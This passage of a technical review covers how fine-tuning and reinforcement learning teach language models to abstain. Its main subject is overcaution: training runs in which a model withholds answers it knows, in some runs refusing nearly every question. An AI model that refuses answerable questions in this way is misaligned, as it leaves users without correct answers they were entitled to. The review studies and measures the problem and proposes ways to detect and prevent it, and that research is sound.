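The ranking clearly helps to find examples worth rewriting. But Luo and colleagues call the added over-refusal minor, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. For every hundred unanswerable questions in the test, the original model wrongly abstained on roughly 14 answerable ones, and this rose to about 30 after the rewriting in the last row. The model also correctly abstained on about 16 more of the unanswerable questions, so its overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at 70%.

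One likely reason is that the researchers rewrote the reply to every selected example, even when its question had an answer. A developer could instead check each selected question and rewrite only the replies that should have been abstentions. The ranking need not take much compute, since examples chosen with the smallest model usually also worked better than random ones for the other three models.

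These tests used questions that nobody can answer, such as questions with a false premise, so they do not show whether rewriting would help a model recognize gaps in its own knowledge. Even among unanswerable questions, the gains were largest for the types used to compute the ranking and much smaller for questions that were subjective or lacked context.

### Transfer to new kinds of questions

Users ask questions that differ from those in the training set, so a trained model also has to recognize its limits on unfamiliar subjects. Zhang and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. On ParaRel, they trained models on about half of the question types and tested them on the rest. The results support their claim for the larger models but not for the smallest.

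| Model | Familiar types: answered | Right when answering | New types: answered | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 45% | 83% | 41% | 44% |
| LLaMA-7B | 44% | 86% | 28% | 70% |
| LLaMA-13B | 44% | 87% | 30% | 76% |

On new types of question, LLaMA-13B got 42% right after ordinary fine-tuning, so abstention still removed far more wrong answers than right ones. OpenLLaMA-3B got 39% right after ordinary fine-tuning. After abstention training, it withheld more than half of its answers, and 44% of the answers it gave were right, a gain of only five points.

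R-Tuning also led LLaMA-13B to decline 96% to 98% of questions with invented concepts, false premises or no known answer, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that abstention generalizes well beyond the training questions, but these tests cannot measure over-refusal.

In tests by Tjandra and colleagues, the benefit of fine-tuning depended on how much the model already knew, because a model that knows most of the answers can lose more correct answers by becoming more cautious. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best on TriviaQA. Training it on one of the other three sets, with answers in full sentences, worsened its accuracy-engagement distance on TriviaQA from 0.192 to between 0.210 and 0.223. On SQuAD, its weakest set, training on other questions improved the distance from 0.583 to between 0.531 and 0.541.

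Zhu and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions. The original Llama-3 answered all of the test questions and got 60% wrong. After training on correctness labels, it answered only 43% of them, but 60% of those answers were wrong. After training with CRaFT, 59% of its answers were wrong, so both methods worked about as well as withholding the original model's answers at random.

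Telling the original model that it could say "I don't know" reduced the error rate to 55% while it answered 70% of the questions. Fine-tuning on TriviaQA made the model less accurate on Natural Questions, so the abstentions may only have offset that loss. Fine-tuning transferred better with Llama 2 7B, and CRaFT cut the error rate among that model's answers from 71% to 59%.

Models may also learn which questions are generally hard rather than which ones they can answer. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions they had tested their models on, and in most comparisons its answers varied more on the ones those models had got wrong. On ParaRel, for instance, the average entropy of its answers was 0.74 for the questions LLaMA-13B had missed and 0.44 for the rest. A model could reduce its training loss by abstaining on questions that look difficult, such as those about obscure people. It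 would then withhold obscure facts it knows and still answer some easy-looking questions wrongly.

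## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can avoid the outdated labels and unintended abstention thresholds of fine-tuning on fixed examples. The model answers the questions during training, so the grades reflect its current ability, and the points for each outcome set the threshold for abstaining.

### Scoring a group of replies

Most recent work on abstention uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It repeats four steps for each training question:

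1. The model writes a group of replies, often eight.
2. A grader compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it a reward, for example +1 if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong.
3. A program turns each reward into an advantage, which is how many standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

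If r_i is the reward for reply i, its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose two of eight replies are right, four are wrong and two abstain. The rewards add up to −2, so their mean is −0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.83. The table compares this group's advantages with those in a group that is mostly right, where the mean reward is +0.50.

| Reply | 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining |
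|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.51 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −2.12 |
| Abstention | +0.30 | −0.71 |

An abstention earns 0 in both groups. This is above the first group's average reward, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question. It is below the second group's average, so the model becomes less likely to abstain on that one.

With these rewards, an abstention is above average whenever wrong replies outnumber right ones. If a wrong answer loses λ points instead of 1, an abstention is above average when:

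right / (right + wrong) < λ / (1 + λ)

This is the threshold in Chow's rule, so GRPO encourages abstention on the questions where abstaining is the right choice under the rule. But eight answers give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on a question. If the model is right 60% of the time, a group of eight will still have more wrong answers than right ones about 17% of the time.

The grader does not compare replies with each other, so self-contradiction affects the rewards only indirectly. If the most common answer has a vote share below one half, most attempts must be wrong, and training encourages abstaining whatever the true answer is. In the bridge example, 1931 has a vote share of 0.6, so training discourages abstaining if the bridge opened in 1931 and encourages it if the bridge opened in 1934.

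The model can learn to withhold a consistent error only if at least one reply in the group is an abstention. Eight identical wrong answers all earn −1, so every advantage is zero. If one of the eight replies is an abstention instead, its advantage is +2.65. A model that abstains 2% of the time will produce at least one abstention in about 15% of groups. Reinforcement learning with an answer key can therefore teach a model to withhold consistent errors, which labels based on semantic entropy cannot do.

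### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the rewards +1, 0 and −1 to models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages of all questions. "Documents" means the prompt included retrieved text.

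| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, documents | Wrong, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| GRPO, abstaining earns −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| GRPO, abstaining earns 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

In the third row, an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer and can never be above average, so the model almost stopped abstaining. That makes it the best baseline for measuring over-refusal. When the reward for abstaining was changed to 0, the model lost about 6 right answers per hundred questions without documents and 8 with them, but avoided 43 and 29 wrong answers respectively. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more right answers, falling from 28.6% to 18.6% without documents. These losses suggest that the model sometimes abstains when it knows the answer, contrary to Wei and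 colleagues' claim that it abstains only when it lacks knowledge. The change is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

The gains were smaller for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. With documents, training reduced its wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% and left its right answers at about 51%.

The trained 8B model also did well on a different kind of question, school mathematics. It abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. The R-Tuning version, trained on the same factual questions, abstained on 91%.

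Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Shifting or scaling all the rewards together does not change the advantages, so each setting corresponds to a threshold in Chow's rule. The results are for CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
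| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which favours the model trained with that penalty. If the score subtracted 3 points instead, the model in the last row would score 3.1 points per hundred questions and the model in the row above would score −1.6.

Coverage fell from 85% to 66% across these settings, so the reward gives some control over coverage. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards. They also attribute TruthRL's advantage over strong selective answering at the same coverage mainly to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

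The quality of the grading matters too. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model as the grader. When they replaced it with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on 96% of questions and got none right, probably because the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wording and so made abstaining look better than it was.

Wei and colleagues also tried using fixed labels for which questions the model couldn't answer. Before training, the model attempted each question 256 times, and if it was never right, abstaining on that question earned +1. This lowered the score on CRAG (right answers minus wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7. The researchers attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which also go out of date in supervised fine-tuning.

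### Training for different penalties

*Honesty over Accuracy* calls its training method Reinforced Hesitation. It uses the same rewards as Chow's rule (1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer) and trains a separate model for each value of λ. The first experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

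The second set of experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows results on 2,538 test problems, with 16 attempts at each. Some entries are calculated from the published rates.

| Training penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

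At λ = 1, the model gave about five fewer wrong answers per hundred attempts than the model trained without a penalty, and only one fewer right answer. At λ = 10, it gave about 26 fewer right answers. If the λ = 10 model could still solve as many problems as the model trained without a penalty when forced to answer, about three quarters of its abstentions were over-refusals.

This is largely what the penalty should produce. With a threshold of 0.91, a model should withhold an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. If 10 points is the right deduction for each error, the most cautious model scores about 35 points per hundred attempts, compared with 25 for the model trained at λ = 1 and −25 for the one trained at λ = 0. A developer who sets a high penalty when errors do less harm than this will simply lose right answers.

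Training one model for every penalty is inconvenient, so *Honesty over Accuracy* also tested a single model whose training prompts stated the penalty. The model abstained more as the penalty rose, but the effect was weak, and it did not match the models trained separately for each penalty.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, had more success with a single model. Their prompts described five levels of caution in words, from "always attempt an answer" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". They also replaced the usual objective, the average reward, because training on it can end in a model that always abstains. If abstaining is worth c points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, the new objective is:

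J = (1 − c) · ln P(right) + c · ln(1 − P(wrong))

Suppose the model is right on a fraction p of its attempts at a question, and training can change only how often it attempts it. If p is below c, the model should always abstain under the usual objective, but the new objective, J, is highest when it attempts the question (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. For the bridge, with p = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the model should answer half the time, giving the right year in 30% of replies and a wrong one in 20%. It keeps attempting questions it often gets wrong, so it can still learn to solve them, but it also gives answers it would withhold under Chow's rule.

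On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by 3.1 percentage points, compared with training that gave no credit for abstaining. At most 20.9% of answers were right without that credit, so the cautious setting eliminated at least a seventh of the right answers. It removed more than twenty wrong answers for each right answer lost.

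### Changing the weight of an abstention

Two methods from 2026 adjust the advantage of an abstention to the results in each group. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reward for abstaining can lead a model that is mostly wrong to stop trying to solve problems. If the model is mostly right, the reward for abstaining falls below the group's average, so the model learns never to abstain.

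Their second complaint is less convincing. They give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r_u, and show that the advantage of abstaining turns negative exactly when:

P_r > r_u / (1 − r_u) · P_w

Here P_r and P_w are the shares of right and wrong replies in the group. With r_u = 0.8, this means that more than 80% of the attempts are right, in which case the model should also answer under Chow's rule. However, a model that reasons before answering may detect an error in its working in one reply. Abstaining in that reply can be sensible even if the other seven are right, but a fixed reward discourages it.

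UCPO calculates the advantages of right and wrong replies without counting the abstentions. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor γ, where P_u is the share of abstentions:

γ = P_w/(P_u + P_w) · (1 − P_u) − P_r/(P_r + P_w) · P_u

The first term favours abstaining when errors are common and abstentions are rare. The second discourages abstaining when the model is often right but abstains a lot.

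*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler change. It keeps TruthRL's rewards and advantages, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the fraction of attempts in the group that are right. The table applies the three methods to the groups from the first example, leaving out UCPO's extra adjustment for small groups.

| Advantage of an abstention | 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining |
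|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | +0.30 | −0.71 |
| TIAR | +0.63 | −1.37 |
| UCPO | +0.59 | +0.02 |

TIAR roughly doubles the effect in both directions, but the threshold stays at 0.5 because the advantage still changes sign when half the attempts are right. UCPO no longer discourages abstaining in the second group, even though five of the six attempts are right. This makes over-refusal more likely on questions the model can usually answer.

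UCPO's results on multiple-choice questions fit that concern. The table covers MMLU-Redux2, a corrected version of MMLU. The percentages were calculated from the published scores. The fixed reward of 0.5 is equivalent to TruthRL's rewards.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reward for abstaining | 86.8 | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed reward of 0.5 | 84.5 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
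| Qwen3-8B, UCPO | 80.0 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reward for abstaining | 71.2 | 28.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed reward of 0.5 | 65.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UCPO | 60.1 | 14.0 | 26.0 |

With Qwen3-8B, UCPO lost about seven right answers per hundred questions and avoided only five wrong ones. The model trained without a reward for abstaining got 88% of all questions right, but only 55% of those on which UCPO abstained. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that UCPO finds questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. That is reasonable, and some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses among the options. But with a penalty of 1 per error, a model should answer questions that it gets right 55% of the time.

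UCPO did much better with Llama-3.1-8B on hard mathematics. On MATH500, a 500-problem test, the model trained with UCPO got 45% right and 29% wrong, compared with 44% and 56% after training without a reward for abstaining. With the fixed reward of 0.5, the model got only 16% right because it abstained on most problems. Changing the weight of an abstention therefore seems most useful when the model starts out with few right answers.

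The evidence for TIAR is weaker. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG and tested them on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The main measure was the F1 score for abstention, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained with the share of abstentions that were justified. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 subsets. If the methods were equally good and there were no ties, TIAR would do at least that well about 36% of the time. Pan and colleagues claim the best F1 scores in five of six categories in the abstract, but in the results section they name one category for Llama and two for Qwen.

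TIAR preserved accuracy, which averaged 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it. The order of the calculation probably matters, because accuracy fell by 0.8 points when Pan and colleagues included the changing reward in the group's average. Abstentions on hard questions then raised the average and reduced the advantage of the rare right answers. These results come from one training run per setting.

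### Rewarding abstention only on unanswerable questions

Another kind of reward depends on the question instead of the model's success rate. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about changing facts, such as who was married to someone in a given year, and provided a passage of text with each question. "No Answer" earned 1 point if the dataset marked the question as unanswerable and 0 otherwise. A right answer earned up to 2 points, and a wrong one earned partial credit for any words it shared with the reference answer.

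After fine-tuning on worked examples and then reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave exact answers more often than GPT-4o, by 3.5 percentage points on the easier questions and 5.8 on the harder ones. It also recognized unanswerable questions 20% more often than a version with fine-tuning alone. But Zhou and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning risked making models overconfident.

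The rewards help explain that risk. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a question has an answer but has only a 10% chance of getting it right. Ignoring partial credit, guessing earns 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19 points on average, while "No Answer" earns 0.05. Such a reward trains the model to check whether the passage contains an answer, but guessing still earns more than abstaining when the model's knowledge or reasoning is unreliable.

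### Rewards built from agreement

All the methods described so far need an answer key. If agreement among a model's replies could replace the key, a developer could train on any question that users ask. A program would treat the most common answer to each question as correct and reward the replies that match it. Pan and colleagues describe a method by An and Xu (2025) that clusters replies by meaning and decides which are correct by comparing each cluster's size with a threshold set by hand. UCPO and TIAR also calculate their adjustments from groups of sampled replies, but they grade those replies with an answer key.

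To calculate the risk, suppose the bridge opened in 1934, and in a group of eight replies, five give 1931, two give 1934 and one abstains. The table shows the advantages with an answer key and when the majority answer replaces it.

| Reply | Answer key | Majority treated as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 (wrong) | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| 1934 (right) | +1.60 | −1.60 |
| Abstention | +0.44 | −0.44 |

The sign of every advantage is reversed, so training on the majority answer makes the wrong year more likely and both the right year and abstaining less likely. After enough repetitions, all eight replies will give 1931, and sampling will no longer reveal the error. The advantages will then all be zero, so further training of this kind cannot correct it.

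The program could limit the damage by treating the most common answer as correct only when its vote share is at least 0.9, and rewarding abstention when the share is lower. In the invented set of 1,000 questions used earlier to choose a threshold, 560 questions have a vote share that high, and the most common answer is wrong on 71 of them. If training worked perfectly, the model would give those 560 answers every time and abstain on the other 440. Its errors would fall from 309 to 71, but it would withhold 202 answers that it had right. The number of unanimous errors would rise from 36 to 71, and repeated sampling could no longer detect any of them.

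No published experiment seems to test directly whether rewards for agreement, or for abstaining when samples conflict, increase consistent errors. The nearest evidence is from *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, where repeated training on a model's own output sharpened its answers without any such reward. A reward for agreement could therefore plausibly sharpen them more, but how many errors it would make consistent depends on how often the majority answer is wrong. A developer could measure this by counting unanimous wrong answers on a held-out set of questions with known answers, before and after training.

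## Why training can end in refusing everything

Some reinforcement learning runs end with a model that abstains on nearly every question, including those it can answer. This happened on the logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 points per error, but it can also happen with a much smaller one. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. With the smallest of three batch sizes, the model soon abstained on every question. All replies in each group then earned 0, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

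Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Among groups that contained both abstentions and answers, the most common kind had no right answers. Abstaining always scores above average in such a group, so early training strongly encourages it. This explains why the model stops answering questions it gets wrong, but not why it stops answering ones it gets right.

It also doesn't explain why a common safeguard can fail. Many developers subtract a penalty, β · KL, from the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty should keep a model that used to answer nearly everything from becoming one that answers nothing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why it may not.

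### How the reward and the KL penalty weaken together

Suppose the model answers a question with probability σ(v):

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

Here v is the log-odds of answering. At v = 0 the model answers half the time, and at v = −7 it answers about once in 1,000 attempts. If the answer has probability q of being right, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ points on average, as in Chow's rule, and abstaining earns 0. The average reward is therefore σ(v) · m. Its gradient, which determines how strongly training changes v, is σ′(v) · m, where:

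σ′(v) = σ(v) · (1 − σ(v))

This factor is close to zero when the model almost never answers. Such a model rarely produces an answer that a grader could reward or penalize, so it learns little about whether answering would increase its reward.

Che and colleagues point out that the gradient of the KL penalty contains the same factor:

d/dv KL(σ(v) ‖ σ(v₀)) = σ′(v) · (v − v₀)

The left side is the rate at which the divergence between the current and starting probabilities of answering changes with v. On the right, v₀ is the starting log-odds, so v − v₀ is how far the model has moved. Subtracting β times this from the reward gradient gives the total:

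total gradient = σ′(v) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

For example, suppose 80% of the training questions are hard and the model gets them right 25% of the time, while the other 20% are known and it gets them right 95% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering earns an average of −3.13 points on the hard questions, +0.73 on the known ones, and −2.36 over the whole set. The table assumes that v is the same for every question, that the model starts by answering 88% of them, and that β is 0.01.

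| Answer rate | Mean reward | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −2.07 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.18 | −0.59 | +0.005 |
| 1% | −0.024 | −0.023 | +0.0007 |
| 0.1% | −0.0024 | −0.0024 | +0.00009 |

The pull towards the starting model grows relative to the push, but very slowly. At an answer rate of 0.1%, the pull is only 4% as strong as the push. The two would balance only after v had fallen by about 236, when the model would effectively never answer. Long before then, both become so weak that further training barely changes the model.

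### Three conditions for collapse

In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it.

**Answering everything loses points on average.** The model's average accuracy on the training questions must be below Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ). In the example, accuracy is 39% and the threshold is 82%. Hard factual questions make this condition easy to meet. When AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test with a penalty of 1, launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. The models could abstain, so they would probably have scored even lower by answering everything.

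**Questions share one bounded readout.** If each question had its own v, training would raise v on the known questions and lower it on the hard ones, which is what Chow's rule requires. But a model uses the same weights for every question. Che and colleagues represent this with a formula of the form:

v = c₀ + c₁ · φ

Here φ is an internal signal between 0 and 1, such as how familiar a question seems, while c₀ and c₁ are the same for all questions. Training on the hard questions lowers c₀, which makes the model less likely to answer the known ones too. Since φ cannot exceed 1, familiarity can add at most c₁ to v. If c₀ has fallen to −10, c₁ must rise above 10 before the model answers even the most familiar question more than half the time. Once c₀ is that low, the gradient is tiny, so c₁ grows slowly.

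Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that a tendency to abstain can carry over to other tasks. After training on Natural Questions with fixed rewards, Llama abstained on 28% of the reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard, up from 2% before training, but on only 3% of school mathematics problems.

The factor σ′(v) appears because the model makes a discrete choice during training between answering and abstaining. If it instead had to answer every question and state its confidence, the grader could check whether each answer was right.

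Che and colleagues simulated a training set in which half the questions had an accuracy of 90% and the other half 20%. With λ = 4.5 and a clear internal signal, the best policy would answer 47% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. With λ = 1, the average accuracy of 55% was above the threshold of 50%, and the policy did not collapse.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

As the answer rate falls in the example, the mean reward rises from −2.07 to almost 0. The best policy would answer only the known questions and earn 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145 points on average. A model that answers nothing therefore gets about 93% of the possible improvement in reward, even though it gives no right answers.

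The mean loss (the mean reward with its sign reversed) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. The reward curve therefore rises steeply and then levels off, as it often does in successful training. The number of wrong answers also falls towards zero, so a developer would have to look at coverage to see the problem.

### How normalization erases the penalty

Che and colleagues identify a second fault in GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that only one of G replies is an answer, with reward r, and the rest are abstentions. The mean reward is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the answer is:

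A = (r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

The size of r cancels out, leaving only its sign. In a group of eight with λ = 4.5, a wrong answer gives a mean of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 1.49, so its advantage is (−4.5 + 0.56)/1.49 = −2.65. A right answer has an advantage of +2.65. The last row of the table averages the two for a question that the model gets right 70% of the time.

| The only answer in the group | Without dividing | After dividing |
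|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.88 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| Average at 70% right | −0.57 | +1.06 |

With a penalty of 4.5, the model should abstain on this question, because 70% is below the threshold of 82%. But after the division, training encourages it to answer, because a wrong answer now counts only as much as a right one and the threshold drops to 50%. Raising the penalty to 9 or 100 would not change this.

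The effect is strongest when the model answers much less often than once per group. When it answers more often, the penalty still affects the direction of training. On questions with an accuracy between 50% and 82%, training therefore discourages answering when the model answers often but encourages it when the model rarely answers. If each question had its own v, the answer rate would settle at a low level that depends on the group size (roughly proportional to 1/G) instead of the penalty.

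To test this, Che and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained only a four-parameter gate on top. At low answer rates, the penalty had no appreciable effect on the push. The answer rate at which this began fell by a factor of 3.8 when they increased the group size from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4. They did not test this fault by fine-tuning the full model.

Two other papers support the concern about dividing. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), dividing in groups of two leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events with and without dividing, and found that dividing made the model's stated probabilities worse but did not significantly change how often its top prediction was right.

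Removing the division restores the intended threshold, but it does not prevent collapse. In the main example, the average accuracy of 39% is below both thresholds, so the model would still learn to abstain.

### The language-model experiments

Che and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, using a method that does not divide by the standard deviation. For 80% of the training questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and for the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. The threshold was 0.82. The model's first token could only be a symbol for answering or one for refusing, and a refusal ended the reply, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering without sampling.

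They then measured this probability on 500 known questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. They made 256 attempts per question, and in each run at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the threshold with 95% confidence at every check.

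A control experiment, run three times, kept the same questions, random choices and KL penalty, but removed the effect of the reward on the hard questions. The median probability of answering the known questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of the original runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reward gradient in the control was 108.

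A single run with Qwen2.5-7B began differently, because this model already abstained on about half the questions it could answer when offered the choice. Its median probability of answering known questions still collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median then recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still withheld about a third of its answers to known questions. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

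The theory predicts a late recovery, because c₁ keeps growing slowly while the model withholds almost every answer. But a developer can't rely on this, because the smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 steps, and stopping the larger run at step 6,000 would have left a model that answered almost nothing.

### Why other runs did not collapse

TruthRL and TIAR also reward abstention as an action, yet their models kept answering. Che and colleagues give two main reasons. Both methods already use a penalty of 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Their training questions may also have been easy enough that a model lost no points by answering everything, particularly when it had documents to consult.

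The second reason is uncertain. Before training, TruthRL's 8B Llama model got more of the test questions wrong than right, even when given documents. If the training questions were about as hard, answering everything would have lost points at first. Che and colleagues correctly add that a rising mean reward is no evidence against collapse, but Wei and colleagues also reported coverage, and their model still answered most of the CRAG questions.

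Another possible explanation is that accuracy improved quickly enough. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes training as a competition between the model giving up on answering and getting better at it. Wei and colleagues' Llama reached 52% on the test questions with documents but no credit for abstaining. A model trained with TruthRL might likewise have passed 50% before it stopped answering, though nobody seems to have checked.

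No one seems to have repeated Che and colleagues' experiment, but Bottman and Oblomkov ran a related one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems, with 0 points for "I don't know". The model initially answered 70% of problems correctly, so answering everything would lose points on average if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeded 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. The penalties below are calculated from their published ratios.

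| Penalty λ | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| about 2.9 | 1 | kept answering |
| about 9.4 | 2 | answered at most 3% of problems |

These results support the first condition, but they do not test whether the KL gradient vanishes. The first run did not end in refusing everything, although its penalty was slightly too high. This fits the idea that accuracy improved in time, though it would have needed to reach about 75%. Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed this effect with control runs on logic problems but not on abstention.

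In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the first condition did not always make a model refuse everything. Llama got only 39% of Natural Questions right before training, but the version in their main comparison answered 46% of them afterwards. Their Qwen2.5-7B model answered only 17%.

Che and colleagues' full-model experiments are convincing but narrow. The researchers used one family of models, short factual questions and a choice made in a single token, and they built the training sets to meet the first condition. Most models can refuse in many wordings, or partway through their reasoning, and those cases remain untested. Che and colleagues' proof for full replies also assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, which is not true of an ordinary language model.

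### What to log during training

Before training starts, a developer can estimate the model's average accuracy, p, on the training questions by forcing it to answer them. Answering everything loses points on average when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above p/(1 − p). In Che and colleagues' training set, average accuracy was about 46% after correcting for grading mistakes, which gives a limit of about 0.85, so even a penalty of 1 would have met the first condition for collapse.

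During training, the developer needs a fixed set of held-out questions that the starting model reliably answers correctly. The following measurements, taken on those questions or on the training groups, would reveal a collapse into refusing everything.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Answer rate on known questions | falls |
| Forced-answer accuracy on known questions | stays high while the answer rate falls |
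| Share of groups in which every reply abstains | rises towards 100% |
| Sizes of the reward and KL gradients | both approach zero |

Forced-answer accuracy is important because a model that has become worse at answering may be right to abstain more. The share of groups in which every response is an abstention is (1 − p)^G, where p is the answer rate and G is the group size. With groups of eight and an answer rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups contain only abstentions and give no reward gradient.

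*Honesty over Accuracy* recommends choosing the penalty by measuring wrong answers, abstentions, accuracy among the answers given and the reward implied by users' needs. These checks should begin at the start of training, because in Che and colleagues' runs coverage had finished falling by step 100.

### Which changes help

Strengthening the KL penalty within its usual range is unlikely to help. In the main example, a model that abstains on everything still scores better than the starting model after the penalty unless β is at least 0.98, and Che and colleagues give typical values of 0.001 to 0.05. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, doesn't help either, because its gradient also contains σ′(v).

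Another common change is to discard groups in which every reply has the same reward and sample new ones. This makes each training step more effective but requires the model to generate more replies. The collapse is just as fast per reply generated.

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it measures the divergence of the starting model from the current one, still pushes the model somewhat towards answering, because the gradient does not vanish as answers become rare. Che and colleagues call this the "reverse KL", whereas *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) uses that name for the usual penalty. In the main example, with β at 0.01, the reversed penalty would stop the answer rate from falling only at about 0.4%. In simulations, penalizing changes to the weights worked better when the internal signal was medium or strong, but the model still answered nothing when the signal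 was weak.

Changing the rewards over time looks more promising. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with rewards that make attempts worthwhile on average, then reducing them once accuracy has improved. For abstention, that means starting with a low penalty for wrong answers and raising it later. They tested this on logic problems where the model could either make a checkable attempt or take a smaller, certain reward. When the rewards changed over time, the model kept attempting at least 67% of problems in all three runs. When they used the final rewards from the start, the share it attempted fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to at most 47%.

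Gao and colleagues also train in two stages. In the first, abstaining gets no credit on half the questions. On the other half, it gets a reward if every answer in the group is wrong and a penalty otherwise. The second stage uses this conditional reward for all questions. The table shows the results on Natural Questions as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Llama right | Llama wrong | Qwen right | Qwen wrong |
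|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for abstaining | 56.3 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
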